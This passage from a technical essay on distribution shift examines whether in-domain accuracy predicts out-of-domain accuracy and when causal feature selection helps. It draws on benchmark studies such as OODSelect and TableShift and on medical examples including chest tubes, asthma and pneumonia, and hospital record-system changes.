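The same model shows why the line can disappear. Suppose several predictors compute Z + wW and differ only in the weight w. As w rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, in-domain accuracy rises from 84.1% to 91.0% to 92.1%. If W's relationship to the label is unchanged in the test population, out-of-domain accuracy rises by the same amounts. If that relationship reverses, out-of-domain accuracy falls from 84.1% to 67.3% to 50.0%, and the predictor with the highest in-domain accuracy has the lowest out-of-domain accuracy.

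Real models also differ in how well they extract the stable feature, and this can restore the rising line between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy even when the shift is harmful. Suppose W keeps only 20% of its strength. A weak model that extracts Z with extra noise of variance 3, and weights the features accordingly, scores 86.8% in-domain and 65.6% out of domain. A better model that extracts Z exactly scores 92.1% and 80.2%. These two models lie on a rising line, yet a model using only Z would beat both in the new population, with 84.1%. A rising line across ordinary models is therefore weaker evidence of a harmless shift than it may seem.

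A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is also ambiguous. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to produce one.

### Does the criticism apply to tables?

According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from two widely used benchmark collections, DomainBed and WILDS. They found that many of the image datasets show accuracy on the line, and that spurious correlations were a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of 2 million public comments from news sites. They judged only a few datasets well specified and recommended looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones. The article mentions image and text datasets but no tabular ones.

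Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt reported in 2023 that in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy were linearly related on TableShift, the tabular benchmark that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. By the misspecification argument, those tasks are therefore a doubtful test of causal features. Evidence of which columns changed their relation to the target would be more direct.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked for these shifts in the three of the 16 tasks with the largest gaps between the causal and all-feature models: income, public health coverage and voting. They used Nastl and Hardt's published estimates of concept shift for individual features. Many non-causal features showed little or no concept shift, while several features on the causal lists showed a lot, including place of birth and race for income, and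 age, poor vision and cognitive difficulty for health coverage.

If these estimates are right, these tasks are the opposite of those where causal selection should help, because it drops non-causal columns that stay reliable and keeps columns whose relation to the target has changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the experts mislabelled some features or that hidden confounders affect them. The true effects may also differ between regions, as Nastl and Hardt suggested. And if the estimates consider one feature at a time, even a true cause can seem to change its relation to the target because another cause correlated with it has become more or less common.

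Three tasks chosen for their large gaps can't represent all 16. But the conditions of the invariance argument probably didn't hold in these three, so it is hard to treat the worst results for causal features as a failure of that argument.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a shift that does favour the causal model:

$$y = a x + s\, b^{\top} r + \text{noise}$$

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed weights, and the noise has variance 1. Among linear regressions trained with s = 1, the all-feature model did better when tested with s = 1, and the causal model did better when tested with s = −1.

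The formula also gives the point between those two values of s where the models have equal error. Assume that x and r are independent and have mean zero, and write B for the variance of the non-causal term at s = 1. The causal model's squared error is 1 + s²B and the all-feature model's is 1 + (1 − s)²B. These are equal at s = 0.5, so the causal model has the lower error once the non-causal term has lost more than half its strength. With B = 1 and a full reversal (s = −1), the causal model's error is 2 and the all-feature model's is 5.

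### Harmful shifts hidden inside an average

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many cases on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to search for such cases. They use a definition of accuracy on the line from 2021:

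$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(acc_{ID}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{OOD}(f))\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f$$

The two accuracies are in-domain and out-of-domain, a now stands for the slope, and ε is the largest permitted distance from the line. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where small gains are hard to achieve. Models with higher in-domain accuracy have higher out-of-domain accuracy if a is positive and lower out-of-domain accuracy if a is negative.

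OODSelect works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data and measure their in-domain accuracy.
2. Record which out-of-domain examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix a subset size S and give every example a selection weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights don't add up to S.
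5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The table gives the largest subsets the researchers found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The percentages come from the reported counts.

| Dataset | Task | Out-of-domain examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | Toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
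| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera-trap images | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth from another source. The correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

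### Does choosing the subset by its results invalidate it?

OODSelect looks for examples on which good models fail, so finding some is unsurprising. But the pattern persisted on models held out from the selection, which it shouldn't have if chance alone produced it. It was weaker when the held-out models came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the full dataset's strong positive correlation. General difficulty doesn't explain the result either, because the correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong.

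These checks make it likely that the subsets are real, but they don't establish that spurious features caused them. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern in held-out models. In a task with two classes, a model that is right about the true class p of the time matches a wrong label 1 − p of the time. If a fraction m of a subset's labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is

$$m + (1-2m)\,p$$

Better models score lower on a subset when more than half of its labels are wrong. If 10% of a dataset's labels were wrong, a search could collect them into a subset of nearly 20% of the data in which accuracy falls as models improve. To explain the chest X-ray subset this way, more than 38% of all the labels in the dataset would have to be wrong, which is hard to believe. Wrong labels are a more plausible explanation for the smaller subsets.

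Salaudeen and colleagues also found some evidence against the labels being mostly wrong. They tested vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the particular task. On the selected examples, these models' accuracy correlated positively with their accuracy on the training population, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 depending on the dataset. If most labels in a subset were wrong, better vision-language models should have scored lower there. The result fits the view that the other models failed because of what they learned in training. But the researchers warn against taking it as evidence of robustness, because the vision-language models may have been trained on some of these public datasets.

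The size of a subset can also exaggerate the harm. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a university news article, quotes one of the researchers saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. A correlation of −0.3 across models is a much weaker result. It means that better models tend to do somewhat worse, but the drop could be a tenth of a percentage point or ten points. A causal-feature predictor would do better only if the drop exceeded its own in-domain loss, and the experiments didn't include such a predictor.

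Someone choosing a model for the whole population would still pick the one with the highest overall accuracy. In the X-ray data, the overall line rises because accuracy on the remaining 23% of images improves more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset declines. The subset matters to someone responsible for those patients, but an analyst can't find it before deployment because the search needs correct labels from the new population.

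### How often do harmful shifts occur?

If naturally occurring shifts seldom make non-causal features harmful, the all-feature model is the better default. Results from methods designed to resist shifts support this position. *Domain Generalization* (2025) collects several, including Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that no algorithm in DomainBed beat carefully tuned ordinary training (minimising average error on the training data) by more than 1%.

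Salaudeen and colleagues would reply that those benchmarks don't contain the relevant shifts. That explains why the methods showed no gain, but we still don't know how common such shifts are outside benchmarks. We can't estimate that from a benchmark built or selected to contain reversals, just as we can't estimate how many people in a city are ill from a hospital's patients.

In the small classification model, the better choice of features depends on how often shifts occur. Using only the stable feature lowers accuracy by 8.0 points when nothing changes and raises it by 34.1 points when the spurious feature's relationship to the label reverses. It therefore has the higher average accuracy if reversals occur in more than 19% of new populations. If the spurious feature instead stops being informative, the gain is 8.1 points, and this would have to happen in about half of new populations for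 the stable feature alone to do better on average.

Causal features had no clear wins in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of clear wins as high as 17%. This limit is rough because the tasks weren't chosen at random. They came from public data that happened to record a suitable split, and many used the same US surveys. The lists of causal features also missed causes, so a correct list might have won where these did not.

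The disagreement is partly about what counts as spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the whole test population. They answer that some harmful patterns, such as the association between gender and occupation, are so widespread that they appear in both training and test data. A model that uses such a pattern can score well on average in both populations and still make worse predictions for the people who don't fit it. This is a good reason to measure accuracy within groups, but a weaker reason to drop non-causal features, since causal features can also predict badly for a minority.

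### Medical cases

The best-known examples of unstable features come from medicine. In one that Stanford HAI describes, researchers trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the images with the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the target, and patients who still need a diagnosis won't have it yet. A model that relies on the tube could miss the patients it is supposed to find. Here, selecting features from the causal graph would correctly exclude the tube.

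Nastl and Hardt name two other cases, and in both the graph is less helpful. The first concerns deaths from pneumonia. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned that asthma patients were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed that treatment. The original researchers chose a simpler and less accurate model because they could inspect it for such errors.

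Yet asthma comes before the outcome and influences a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, partly through the treatment it leads to. If the table doesn't record treatment, asthma is a parent of death in the graph of recorded variables, so a perfect causal selection would keep it. The danger arises when an intervention changes the unrecorded treatment, because the relationship between death and its recorded parents then changes too. Nobody tested the rejected model on patients, so any gain from removing asthma is also unmeasured.

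The second case is a Boston hospital's change of record-keeping system in 2008. Nestor and colleagues reported in 2019 how it affected models that predict death in hospital. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A random forest trained on older records scored 0.29 lower when tested on newer ones. The new system stored many of the same measurements under different codes, so columns that had been informative became empty or changed meaning.

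The researchers then merged the raw codes into clinical concepts, such as a single column for heart rate, which reduced the fall in the score to 0.06. This is strong evidence that unstable features can ruin a model and that repairing them helps, but they grouped the columns by clinical meaning, not causal role. A direct cause of death recorded under an obsolete code would have failed like any other column.

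In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods for making models robust to shifts, using chest X-rays and intensive-care records from several hospitals. None consistently beat ordinary training on the real X-ray data. Some gave limited gains on the intensive-care records, but only when the researchers added an extreme spurious correlation that changed in the test population. The methods searched for invariance automatically, so the study is only indirect evidence about features chosen from a causal graph.

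Later clinical results are more mixed than that early one. OODSelect's chest X-ray subset suggests that harmful reliance can affect most of a new hospital's images without lowering the overall ranking of the better models. However, anchor regression brought only small gains across intensive-care databases.
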